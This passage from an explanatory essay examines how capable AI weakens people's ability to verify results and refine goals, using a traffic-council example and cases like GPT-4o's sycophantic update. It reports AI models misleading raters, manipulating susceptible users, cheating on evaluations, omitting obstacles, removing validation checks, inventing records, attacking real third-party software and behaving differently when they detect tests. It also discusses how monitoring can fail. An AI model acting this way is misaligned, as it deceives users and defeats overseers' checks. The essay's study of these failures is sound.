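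Before launch, the model did well on sets of test questions, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for how useful it will be. A small number of users tried it in a trial against the existing version and seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery as such. None of the required launch tests measured flattery, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

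OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable metrics and a few testers' unease. It chose the metrics, which it has since called the wrong decision. The testers had done what goal discovery requires. They noticed an effect that nobody had specified, judged it by standards that were not in the metrics, and told people who could still have changed the decision.

OpenAI still recovered quickly. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days included a great many conversations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode records that the model had endorsed harmful statements. Nobody has published an estimate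 of the damage comparable to those for Volkswagen.

OpenAI gave two accounts that differ on what the mistake was. In the first, it wrote that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which is a change to the goal. It also promised users more control over the model's personality, since a single default could not suit everyone. It didn't mention in that account that its own testers had doubts.

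In the second account, OpenAI disclosed those doubts and concentrated on its checks. It would test for flattery before each launch, let volunteers try some models early, and allow bad behaviour to block a release even when the ratings were good. But one passage describes a discovery about what the company should want. OpenAI had realised that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. It now planned to treat such conversations as part of its safety work. A test for flattery could have caught the bad update, but it wouldn't have revealed how many people were asking for this kind of advice.

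Whether the goal was wrong depends on which goal you mean. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. The update failed by that standard, and a better check would have shown it. But if the goal was high user ratings, which OpenAI had trained on and then used to decide on the launch, the update met it. An organisation can write down a sound goal and still make decisions using a proxy for it, and good ratings can then outweigh an accurate hunch, as they did here.

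### Who noticed, and how long it took

| | Mid Staffordshire | Volkswagen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated goal** | Save £10 million, and deal with 98% of emergency patients within four hours | Emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile | Make the default personality more intuitive and effective |
| **Result of the checks** | A surplus, a waiting target reported as met and a "good" rating | Passes in the laboratory | Good test scores and approving users |
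| **Who noticed the trouble** | Staff, families and analysts of death rates | Engineers testing cars on the road | Some expert testers, then users and outside experts |
| **First public warning to official finding or admission** | April 2007 to March 2009 | May 2014 to September 2015 | A few days |
| **What changed** | Leadership, staffing and the trust's priorities | The cars and the tests | The weight given to ratings, the tests and the launch rules |

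The faked result stayed hidden longest, at about seven years. After the first public warning, though, the Volkswagen case moved somewhat faster than the hospital's. The university's engineers could compare their measurement with a legal limit, and the company's excuses failed as soon as someone retested the cars. The hospital trust could keep arguing about what its death rates meant until someone outside examined the care. With only one case of each kind, the difference of a few months could easily be an accident, but it is what one would expect if a missed target is easier to demonstrate than a wrong one.

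The Stafford and Volkswagen cases can't be ranked by lives lost, because there is no reliable count of avoidable deaths at Stafford. Even with one, the comparison would depend on scale, since a carmaker's fraud can affect millions of people while a hospital's neglect affects only its patients. The Volkswagen case still shows that faked delivery is not always a minor problem that corrects itself.

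At Stafford and at OpenAI, most of the people who recognised the problem had not set the goal. At Stafford, the officials who chose the four-hour target and the directors who chose the £10 million target did not have to lie in the emergency department or wait for a nurse. They judged the results from summaries that used the targets as the measure. Unless they visited the wards, or someone whose job was to ignore the targets did so for them, they had little chance of learning that the targets were causing harm.

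People who live with a result don't always speak up about it, though. Patients at Stafford often did not insist on food, washing or medicine because they were afraid of upsetting the nurses they depended on, so their relatives were often the ones who complained. A person whose delusion ChatGPT has just praised may be delighted and press thumbs-up, while other people reading the same exchange can more easily see what is wrong with it. The people breathing Volkswagen's exhaust noticed nothing they could report. Sometimes the people who set a goal can learn about the harm only from a third party who is close enough to see it and free to mention it.

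The difficulty of repair also differed, for reasons that had little to do with who was at fault. OpenAI had kept the old model and could put it back in a day, but Stafford could not restore its nursing staff that way. In November 2008, more than two years after the cuts began and a month after the investigators finished, the trust was still 40 nurses below the number it had agreed it needed.

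## How capable AI can weaken verification and goal discovery

In all three cases, somebody who came across the result could see it was bad. A relative at a hospital bedside needed no training to notice that nobody answered the bell, and the engineers in West Virginia needed little more than a car and their instruments. A more capable AI can produce results that nobody nearby understands. It can also write the reports through which people learn about those results, and influence what they think of them. This can happen in at least seven ways, which don't all do the same damage to verification and goal discovery.

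### Results too technical to judge

Suppose the council's AI replaces the old signal timings with a program that resets every light in the city each second. The council can still verify the 29-minute average, because its road sensors measure journeys regardless of what controls the lights. But it would struggle to verify that the program follows an instruction such as "treat every district fairly", because someone would need to understand how the program weighs one street against another.

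Residents can still hear the lorries and complain about them. But before a councillor can revise the goal, she has to connect the noise to something in the plan. No single line of this program sends lorries down a residential street, so she learns less from the same complaint than she did before.

Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe the same difficulty in medical research. The records of an agent's steps are usually too long for a person to review, and the reasons a model gives for an answer don't reliably show how the model reached that answer. Simple results also take time to check. An AI can return 10 to 50 references in ten minutes, but the researcher still has to read them. Lotz and Wenzel cite a finding that when current models searched the web, roughly a quarter to a half of their citations named a real source on the right topic that didn't support the claim.

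The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that AI is reducing the differences in difficulty between research questions, which makes the few far-reaching ones harder to identify. Researchers presumably learn which questions matter partly by struggling with them. If an AI gives them a correct answer, they may miss the experience that would have shown them whether the question was worth asking.

The first AI products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, which Catalini and colleagues point out a person can check in seconds. Using an economic model, they predict a shortage of people who can check longer work, because experts learn to judge by doing routine tasks first. A planner who spent her twenties drawing up bus timetables can spot a bad one quickly, and may also know what a timetable is for. If AI draws up all the timetables, her successors won't get that training. But Catalini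 and colleagues also expect that practice in AI-run simulations could train people faster.

### Effects that come late, far away or for good

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol. Manufacturers added lead to make engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have shown that it worked. That test would not have revealed the harm to people, which came from years of exhaust across whole countries.

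Delay mostly harms goal discovery. Principals tend to choose targets they can measure soon, as the council did, so they can verify the result long before the surprises appear. Delay harms verification when the target is far off, as when councillors order a bridge meant to last 80 years and won't be there to check whether it does.

Distance has a similar effect. If the AI cuts the average by sending lorries through the next town, the people there will complain to their own council. And if an effect is irreversible, like the loss of the demolished bridge, the council learns of the mistake too late to undo it.

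A capable AI makes these problems worse because it does more work before feedback can reveal a mistake. A human planner who takes a year to redesign one district hears from its residents before starting on the next, but an AI that redesigns 12 districts in a week can repeat the same mistake in all of them before any residents respond.

### Reports written in the terms of the goal

An AI that finishes a task usually also writes the report on it, and the obvious way to organize the report is around the instruction. If a council asks for a shorter average commute, the report gives the new average, the number of signals retimed and the date the AI reached the target. Every figure may be right, but because nobody asked about bus passengers, the report doesn't mention those who now stay at home.

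Such a report is good for verification if it is honest, but it is nearly useless for goal discovery, and it does harm if a busy councillor reads it instead of the letters. She could ask for a fuller report, but the complete record of the AI's work would be too long to read, and whoever selected from it could repeat the mistake of the clerk who passed on only the letters about commuting time.

The report may also leave out failures. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety report on those two models, which found them "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which models removed validation checks that were blocking their progress, or made up replacement records without telling the user. Someone who relied on those models' reports could not have verified the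 work either.

Some information comes out only if someone asks for it. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack software belonging to real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

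They were studying what the model did, not what it reported, but the council could have a similar problem. An AI may never mention that its plan puts lorries outside bedrooms, even if it would say so when asked. The council can ask about lorries only once it has thought of them. It could easily ask "What else changed?", but the AI would still have to guess which of thousands of changes people care about.

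### Training on approval

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a right answer from one that merely looks right, this training rewards both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted models' wrong answers before and after the models were trained. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers already knew the right answers.

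| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely got more accurate, but they became much more convincing when they were wrong. On the reading task, they made up better evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong answer. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that still passed the tests people thought to run. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

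The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so laziness doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the trouble came from the original training signal. But the signal for programming was a stand-in for approval, chosen because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

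These models were small and far weaker than today's, and the judges had little time. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. More recent evidence comes from products. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that training on users' ratings could contribute to flattery on a very large scale. The omitted obstacles and invented records from 2026 show that much newer models can also look more successful than they are, although OpenAI hasn't traced those faults to training on approval.

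Wen and colleagues measured only verification, since each question had a right answer. Any effect on goal discovery has to be inferred, but a model that has learned to please is probably less likely to tell the baker that she may not want a second shop.

### AI that changes what people want

An AI can also win approval by changing the person who gives it. Let r(x | p) be how highly someone with preferences p rates a result x. If developers reward the AI for ratings that people give afterwards, it learns to maximise

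r(x | p′),

where p′ is what people prefer once the AI has finished, and the AI may have influenced p′.

Suppose residents would rate a quiet traffic plan 7 out of 10 and a noisy one 4, but would rate the noisy one 8 after a year of cheerful messages about "lively" streets. An AI rewarded for ratings would get the highest reward by choosing the noisy plan and sending the messages.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that training methods that assume fixed preferences can unintentionally reward an AI for influencing people's preferences. They compared eight ways to define an AI's goal when preferences change. Each either allowed unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious. For example, an AI that served only people's initial preferences would resist helping them learn anything that might change their minds.

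Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues then trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. An auditor who sampled conversations at random would therefore mostly see good behaviour. Real people might be harder or easier to manipulate than simulated ones.

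Even if the AI changes what residents prefer, verification still works for a target like a 29-minute average, because sensor readings don't depend on those preferences. It fails if the target is residents' satisfaction. Goal discovery suffers in both cases, because residents judge the result by a standard that the AI helped to produce. They could ask what changed their minds, but they would first have to suspect that something had.

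### New goals before old results are understood

Suppose a traffic plan takes 12 months to show its effects on shops and bus passengers. If the council sets a new target once a year, it knows how the last one turned out before choosing the next. If a fast AI lets it set a new target every month, it will choose 12 more before it sees the full effects of the first. When complaints arrive, they could be about any of 13 plans. The mathematical model of an incomplete goal had a similar condition that the AI had to act slowly compared with the person's updates.

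Speed harms verification only when people do the checking. The council's sensors can keep up with a new plan every day, but a human auditor can't. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies into using unverified work, because companies that wait for a check fall behind.

Lotz and Wenzel report that AI has helped flood research funding programmes with proposals, and that reviewers can hardly cope without using AI themselves. They also cite an American analysis that found AI-assisted proposals were closer to previously funded ideas. If reviewers use AI too, a funding body could spend its money efficiently but on outdated questions.

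A principal can slow down. The council could let the AI draft a plan every day and adopt only one a year, though it would then lose much of the benefit of the AI's speed.

### Training on automatically checkable rewards

Developers also train models on tasks that software can grade, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. This makes AI better at meeting written criteria, but it doesn't directly reward a model for noticing a bad criterion, because the grader can't detect one. Some of the skill may carry over, since newer models were better at inferring unstated rules in Anthropic's experiment with known bugs.

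Capable AI may also change which goals people choose. According to Lotz and Wenzel, researchers gain most from agents when they can define the expected behaviour in advance and test it automatically. They can't fully define in that way how much a research question matters to patients or society. A principal who notices where AI does best will be tempted to pick measurable goals, or to restate other goals to make them measurable. The council chose commuting time partly because it already had the data.

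This training can also make tests less trustworthy. Many of the graded tasks are faulty or impossible, and a model can learn from them that cheating is rewarded. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst such tasks they could find. This model cheated on graded tasks in dozens of ways. On ungraded tasks, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by saying they would grade it and making the grader clearly visible.

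That model was an extreme case, built for the purpose, but ordinary models also cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A model that passes a test may therefore only have found a way around the task.

### The seven mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Effect on verification | Effect on goal discovery |
|---|---|---|
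| **Technical results** | Little, if someone can measure the outcome independently | People notice harm but can't trace it to the goal |
| **Late, distant or irreversible effects** | Little for near targets, serious for distant ones | Evidence comes late, goes to someone else or is no longer useful |
| **Reports in the goal's terms** | Helpful if honest, but they can omit failures | They leave out whatever nobody asked about |
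| **Training on approval** | People accept more wrong work | Pleasing results may discourage second thoughts |
| **Changed preferences** | None for a fixed measurement, serious for a target like satisfaction | People judge by a standard the AI helped to produce |
| **Speed** | Human checks fall behind, automatic ones keep up | New goals come before the evidence, and causes get mixed up |
| **Automatically checkable rewards** | AI meets written criteria better, but may cheat on tests | Little direct help, and a pull towards measurable goals |

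In most rows, capable AI weakens goal discovery more than verification, mainly because sensors and other independent measurements protect verification. Where the principal has no such measurements, capable AI weakens verification too.

### Agents that check their own work

A principal without the time or skill to check an agent's work may leave the checking to the agent. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works with ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They identified when an agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that solution on a fresh system and ran the official grader on it, so that they could compare the agent's own verdict with the grader's.

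The agents checked their solutions more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they caught. Only 52% of the solutions that passed an agent's own check were correct. Still, the work after the first solution raised the success rate by an average of 25 percentage points.

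A pass was weak evidence partly because many first solutions were wrong. Suppose, in round numbers, that 30 out of 100 solutions are right, and that the check passes 90% of right solutions and 39% of wrong ones. It will then pass 27 right solutions and about 27 wrong ones. If 90 of the 100 were right, the same check would pass 81 right solutions and about 4 wrong ones, so 95% of passes would be correct. A pass from a better agent is therefore more reliable even if the agent checks no more carefully, although people also tend to give better agents harder tasks.

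Luo and colleagues also found a way to improve the checking. They let a weaker model produce a solution, had a stronger one check and repair it, and trained the weaker model on what the stronger one did. This raised the success rates of three models by 10 to 17 percentage points. The training helps only with verification, because a repair counts as successful if it satisfies the official grader. An agent that checked the traffic plan this way might find a faulty signal, but it would have no reason to question the 30 minutes.

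### Models that can tell they are in a test

Developers test a model before release partly to predict how it will behave afterwards, and the prediction may fail if the model can tell a test from real work. More capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in a test, and OpenAI warns that a setting which seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes a risk report in which Anthropic says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

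Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones. Every model did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching.

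Part of the gap seems to come from what models thought the test was about. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they presumably treated the warnings as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched real ones. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help compare models even though it gave the wrong success rate.

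Test awareness could also affect goal discovery. A council might try a plan in one district to find out whether residents like it. If the AI treats the trial as a test and takes unusual care over residential streets, the residents will approve of a more careful version of the plan than the rest of the city will get.

Developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so they also watch agents at work, often by having a second AI read an agent's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which draws on 25 interviews with experts, warned that this could get harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties such monitoring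 depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. This monitoring is also a form of verification, so a monitor that looks for forbidden actions would let the lorries through, because the instruction allowed them.

### Wentworth's argument that iteration fails

Goal refinement is a kind of iterative design, in which people try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In a 2022 essay, Wentworth argues that the worst dangers from powerful AI lie where this process fails, because people will probably fix the problems they can see. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer knows about it. Wentworth thinks training AI on human approval hides problems in the same way.

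People can miss a problem even when nobody conceals it. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works as promised and publishes the design without thinking to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb. Wentworth also thinks that trial and error can't settle what people want, since an AI that has persuaded them looks just as successful as one that has helped them understand. If so, the council could receive every letter and still revise its goal in the wrong direction.

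Critics answered that iteration can partly work, since training on approval fixes some problems while hiding others, and early failures can teach researchers to build better methods. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway because their customers complain, so extra work on those problems does little about the hidden ones.

A longer reply comes from Max Harms, an AI researcher and novelist, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. Harms imagines an AI of roughly human ability, running as thousands of copies, that its makers have trained to accept correction and shutdown. Specialists read its reasoning, examine its inner workings and set traps for it. Harms considers the plan reckless and expects it to fail, but denies that failure is certain. By Harms's rough guesses, a sudden jump in ability has a 25% chance of ruining the plan, deception or hidden problems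 50%, and confusion about what to aim for 70%. The chance of escaping all three is then

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11.

The multiplication assumes that the three dangers are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance of escaping them all is higher, though it can't exceed 0.3. Harms rates confusion about the aim, a failure of goal discovery, as the most likely of the three. To reduce that risk, Harms would have other programs paraphrase the AI's arguments before sceptical philosophers and researchers see them, so that a persuasive style has less influence.

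A commenter on the essay objects that training acts only on what an AI produces, so an AI can score well by writing what sounds like an honest search of its own mind for bad plans. This may be easier than actually searching. Harms compares the situation to teaching algebra. A student who passes harder and harder tests might still be cheating, but each pass is evidence of understanding. People can also learn what an animal wants by experiment, for instance by playing the sound of running water to a beaver and seeing whether it builds a dam over the speaker. Harms accepts that a beaver doesn't know anyone is watching, and the findings on test awareness make this difference between beavers and AIs hard to dismiss.

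The two sides disagree about how closely what people can observe tracks what they care about. The critic commenting beneath the essay thinks that people who measure a proxy usually end up measuring something else, but accepts that market feedback can work when enough customers recognise a problem. Enough people recognise street noise as a problem, but too few recognised the harm from leaded petrol. Wentworth's argument is therefore strong for harms that nobody affected can recognise, but much weaker for a traffic plan that keeps people awake, because they know the noise is the cause.

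How people respond to a problem they have noticed also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken an internal model offline to build new safeguards. Mowshowitz discusses this in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* and argues that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that patching each symptom leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". A council that bans lorries from one street after another is patching symptoms, and would do better to ask why pursuing its target keeps leading to lorries being sent past people's homes.

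### How AI can make results easier to understand

Capable AI can also help people judge results. Lotz and Wenzel used an AI system to search the literature for their own article. It summarised papers, supported its assessments with direct quotations and looked for evidence both for and against their arguments. They say they couldn't have surveyed such a broad field in the time available without it. The system sometimes gave one-sided assessments or got authors' names wrong, and Lotz and Wenzel themselves read every work they cited.

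They also describe a system for cancer doctors that gives its sources at each step, so a doctor can check one doubtful step without retracing all the reasoning. If a tool has a fixed task, developers can test it once, as laboratories do with an analyser, and then rely on it. This makes technical results easier to verify, although someone still has to check whether the agent chose the right tool.

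AI can also look for failures that people would miss. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to vary a model's tasks and surroundings until it misbehaves. These agents found the invented records. Such failures may be too rare to show up in ordinary use, and no human team could try as many variations.

An AI could help with goal discovery by reading all of the council's letters, including those in languages no councillor speaks. Suppose 11 letters out of 3,000 mention a missed hospital appointment. A councillor who reads a few dozen would probably see none of them, or one at most, but an AI could show her all 11. Whether it does depends on what the council asks for. A summary of opinions on journey times will probably leave out the appointments, but if the council asks for anything that has made residents' lives harder, with the original letters attached, it may learn about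 a problem it had never thought to measure.

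## What could replace first-hand experience of results

The council's letters come from people who have lived with the traffic plan, even when an AI sorts them. If the letters arrive too late, or if an AI has influenced what people write, the council needs another way to learn the same things. Any substitute should be able to reveal faults in the goal that nobody had thought of, not only check delivery better. The council's target had two such faults. It allowed lorries onto residential streets, and it aimed for short journeys when unpredictable journey times were wearing people out.

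### Simulated consequences

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice straight away has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making that guess too hopeful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome first. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. If U is how well things turn out for the user, an ordinary rating depends on

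E[U | what the user believes after the advice],

where E means the average over possible outcomes. A rating in RLHS depends on

E[U | what the simulator predicts].

The simulator makes its prediction without seeing the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Even a poor simulator can help, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products. Only the chatbot can see the table of their features, so a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution has to ask it which ones have that. The shopper's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A large language model plays the shoppers and the raters.

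When the simulated raters judged the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One chatbot ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a utility of −0.71. Chatbots trained on these immediate ratings told shoppers that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the raters saw simulated outcomes first, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18. Liang and colleagues then replaced the simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, and utility was still 0.12.

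In another test, 200 people rated advice from two trained chatbots before and again after learning how their purchase had turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. They learned only whether the product met a requirement that the researchers had given them. RLHS therefore restored the verification that the first chatbot's exaggerations had taken away, but it didn't let people discover that the requirement itself was wrong. For example, nobody could learn from a month with an 8K television that there was hardly anything to watch in 8K.

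A longer simulation would reveal more. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps into the future, whatever happens later can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ, which is below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when raters see nothing of the future, 3.1 when they see ten steps and 0.05 when they see fifty. Showing raters more steps helps with late effects, but if the simulator leaves out an effect, such as noise, more steps won't reveal it.

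The council's planners might already have a traffic simulator for predicting journey times, but it would show neither fault. It doesn't model how traffic affects people in their bedrooms. If it uses average speeds, every simulated bus on a route takes the same time, so no simulated commuter has to leave home early to be sure of arriving on time. A language model asked to write a year of diary entries for a retired man on a side street would do better. Lorries would probably turn up in the diary, because many people have written about them. A language model used this way can pass on what people elsewhere have already learned from results, which may be new to the council, but it is less likely to predict something that nobody has lived through.

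### AI that helps people find out what they want

A user asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is too formal and the second too emotional, and she reads several more before she realises that she wants something restrained but revealing. If the chatbot had asked her at the start what tone she wanted, she couldn't have answered. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to help people like her.

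They train the models on simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from vague to specific. A simulated user may begin by wanting a poem about an animal, without knowing that it should be a pet, and a cat. She can ask only for what she has discovered so far. If I(t) is the set of wishes she has discovered by round t, then

I(t+1) = I(t) ∪ {more specific wishes that the reply asks about or satisfies}.

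Near misses also count a little. For example, a draft about a dog can lead the user to realise that she wants a pet. The model earns one point for each wish she discovers and loses up to one point if its reply is too long.

Kim and colleagues measured the share of wishes that simulated users discovered within five rounds, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. In creative writing, one small model's share was 35% before training, 39% when the researchers only instructed it to help users explore, and 45% for its best trained version. The gains were uneven, and another model showed none in technical writing. A rival model trained to ask clarifying questions did slightly worse on all three tasks than the model it was based on, because simulated users couldn't answer the questions.

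Seventy-five people then wrote a story, a poem or an essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants said the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

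The formula only adds wishes, because Kim and colleagues assume that users never abandon a wish once they discover it. They acknowledge that real people sometimes do, and they found a genuine reversal in only four of the 75 conversations they checked. But when researchers ask someone to write a poem, that person has little reason to decide against it. Among the tweet graders whose criteria drifted, two relaxed a criterion they had started with, which the formula doesn't allow.

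Because of this assumption, the method rewards a model for making a goal more specific, whether or not the goal is sound. Such a model could help the baker discover that her second shop should be small, near the station and closed on Mondays. It would get no reward for helping her see that she didn't want a second shop. It might uncover the council's wish for quiet streets by sketching a plan that includes lorries, but "short journeys" would stay at the top of the tree.

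Another approach starts from what people do instead of what they ask for. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer for a week. It groups what the screenshots show into actions, then into activities, then into long-term goals, which the person can edit. The 14 participants, who had answered questions about their lives beforehand, gave 80% of the goals a positive score for accuracy. One said that a version of Tempo that didn't use those answers had described her in words she would never have used for herself but should consider using.

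Tempo could detect that the baker looks up part-time managers at midnight, so it might question her plan for a second shop before she does. But it also makes confident mistakes, and one participant had to correct its claim that they were becoming a software engineer. The goals it inferred leaned towards work, probably because the screenshots mostly showed people working. This bias matters for anyone with a misconceived goal, because screenshots of someone planning a shop every evening would suggest that she'd enjoy running it, even if she wouldn't. The method also requires a week of surveillance, although participants could pause it and exclude applications.

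### AI that is unsure of the goal

An AI could also treat the stated goal as a clue to what the principal wants. Researchers study this idea with assistance games, in which a human and a robot share a reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot has to infer the goal from what the human does. As long as it is uncertain about the goal, it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

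Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how such a robot can still go wrong. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At some point, the human's shape requires a block at the side, while the other shape could continue with a block at the side or on top. If b is the robot's initial belief in the right shape, then after seeing the human place a block at the side, its belief is at most

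2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot goes on to build the wrong shape whatever move the human makes. To fix this, Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that assumes the human chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, so the robot can infer the intended shape from a single block placed at the side.

This solves a communication problem. The human knew from the beginning which shape she wanted. If she would have disliked the finished shape, the better robot would still have built it, only sooner.

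*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the human's preferences to change. In each round, the human observes their own, possibly new, preference and acts, and the assistant responds. The paper gives efficient methods that let the human and assistant approach, over many rounds, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

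The guarantee requires that the whole sequence of preferences be fixed before the first round. If preferences can respond to earlier rounds, there are proven fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn. In goal refinement, preferences do respond, because the council wants something new after it sees what the last plan did.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, drop the assumption that the human knows the goal. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", with different average payoffs that the player doesn't know. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

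1. The human suggests an arm.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls that arm or another one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the payoff.

The payoffs stand for how much the human turns out to like something, such as a way of arranging her desk. The pair tries to keep its regret low, which is the total it loses by not always pulling the best arm:

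regret after T rounds = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here μ* is the best arm's average payoff and μ(aₜ) is the average payoff of the arm pulled in round t.

Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can help if the human suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than she suggests any other arm. The robot pulls every arm at longer and longer intervals and otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most often. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. Without the robot, she might have settled on a decent arm and never tried the best one.

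A robot that assumes a person already knows what she likes can make things worse. It always picks the option she has suggested most often, so she sees only that option's payoffs and keeps suggesting it. They have a real chance of staying with the wrong option forever. An assistant that treats a first instruction as a settled preference could keep its principal stuck with the wrong choice in the same way.

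The robot also needs her suggestions to carry enough information about what she experienced. If it is to choose a wrong arm with probability at most f, her suggestions must contain at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits

of information about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and f = 0.1, that is 0.8 bits.

A player who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" sticks with an arm that has just paid and otherwise switches at random. She does badly alone because a single loss makes her leave even the best arm. But when arms either pay or don't, the robot can work out from each of her suggestions whether the last round paid. It can then play as well as the best possible player who sees the payoffs herself. A player who does better alone may reveal less about each payoff, and so do worse than her with the robot's help.

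Chan and colleagues simulated this with four arms and 50 rounds, and trained a robot for each type of player. The table shows how much the total reward changed when the robot helped.

| Player | Robot with the right model of the player | Robot that assumes the player already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
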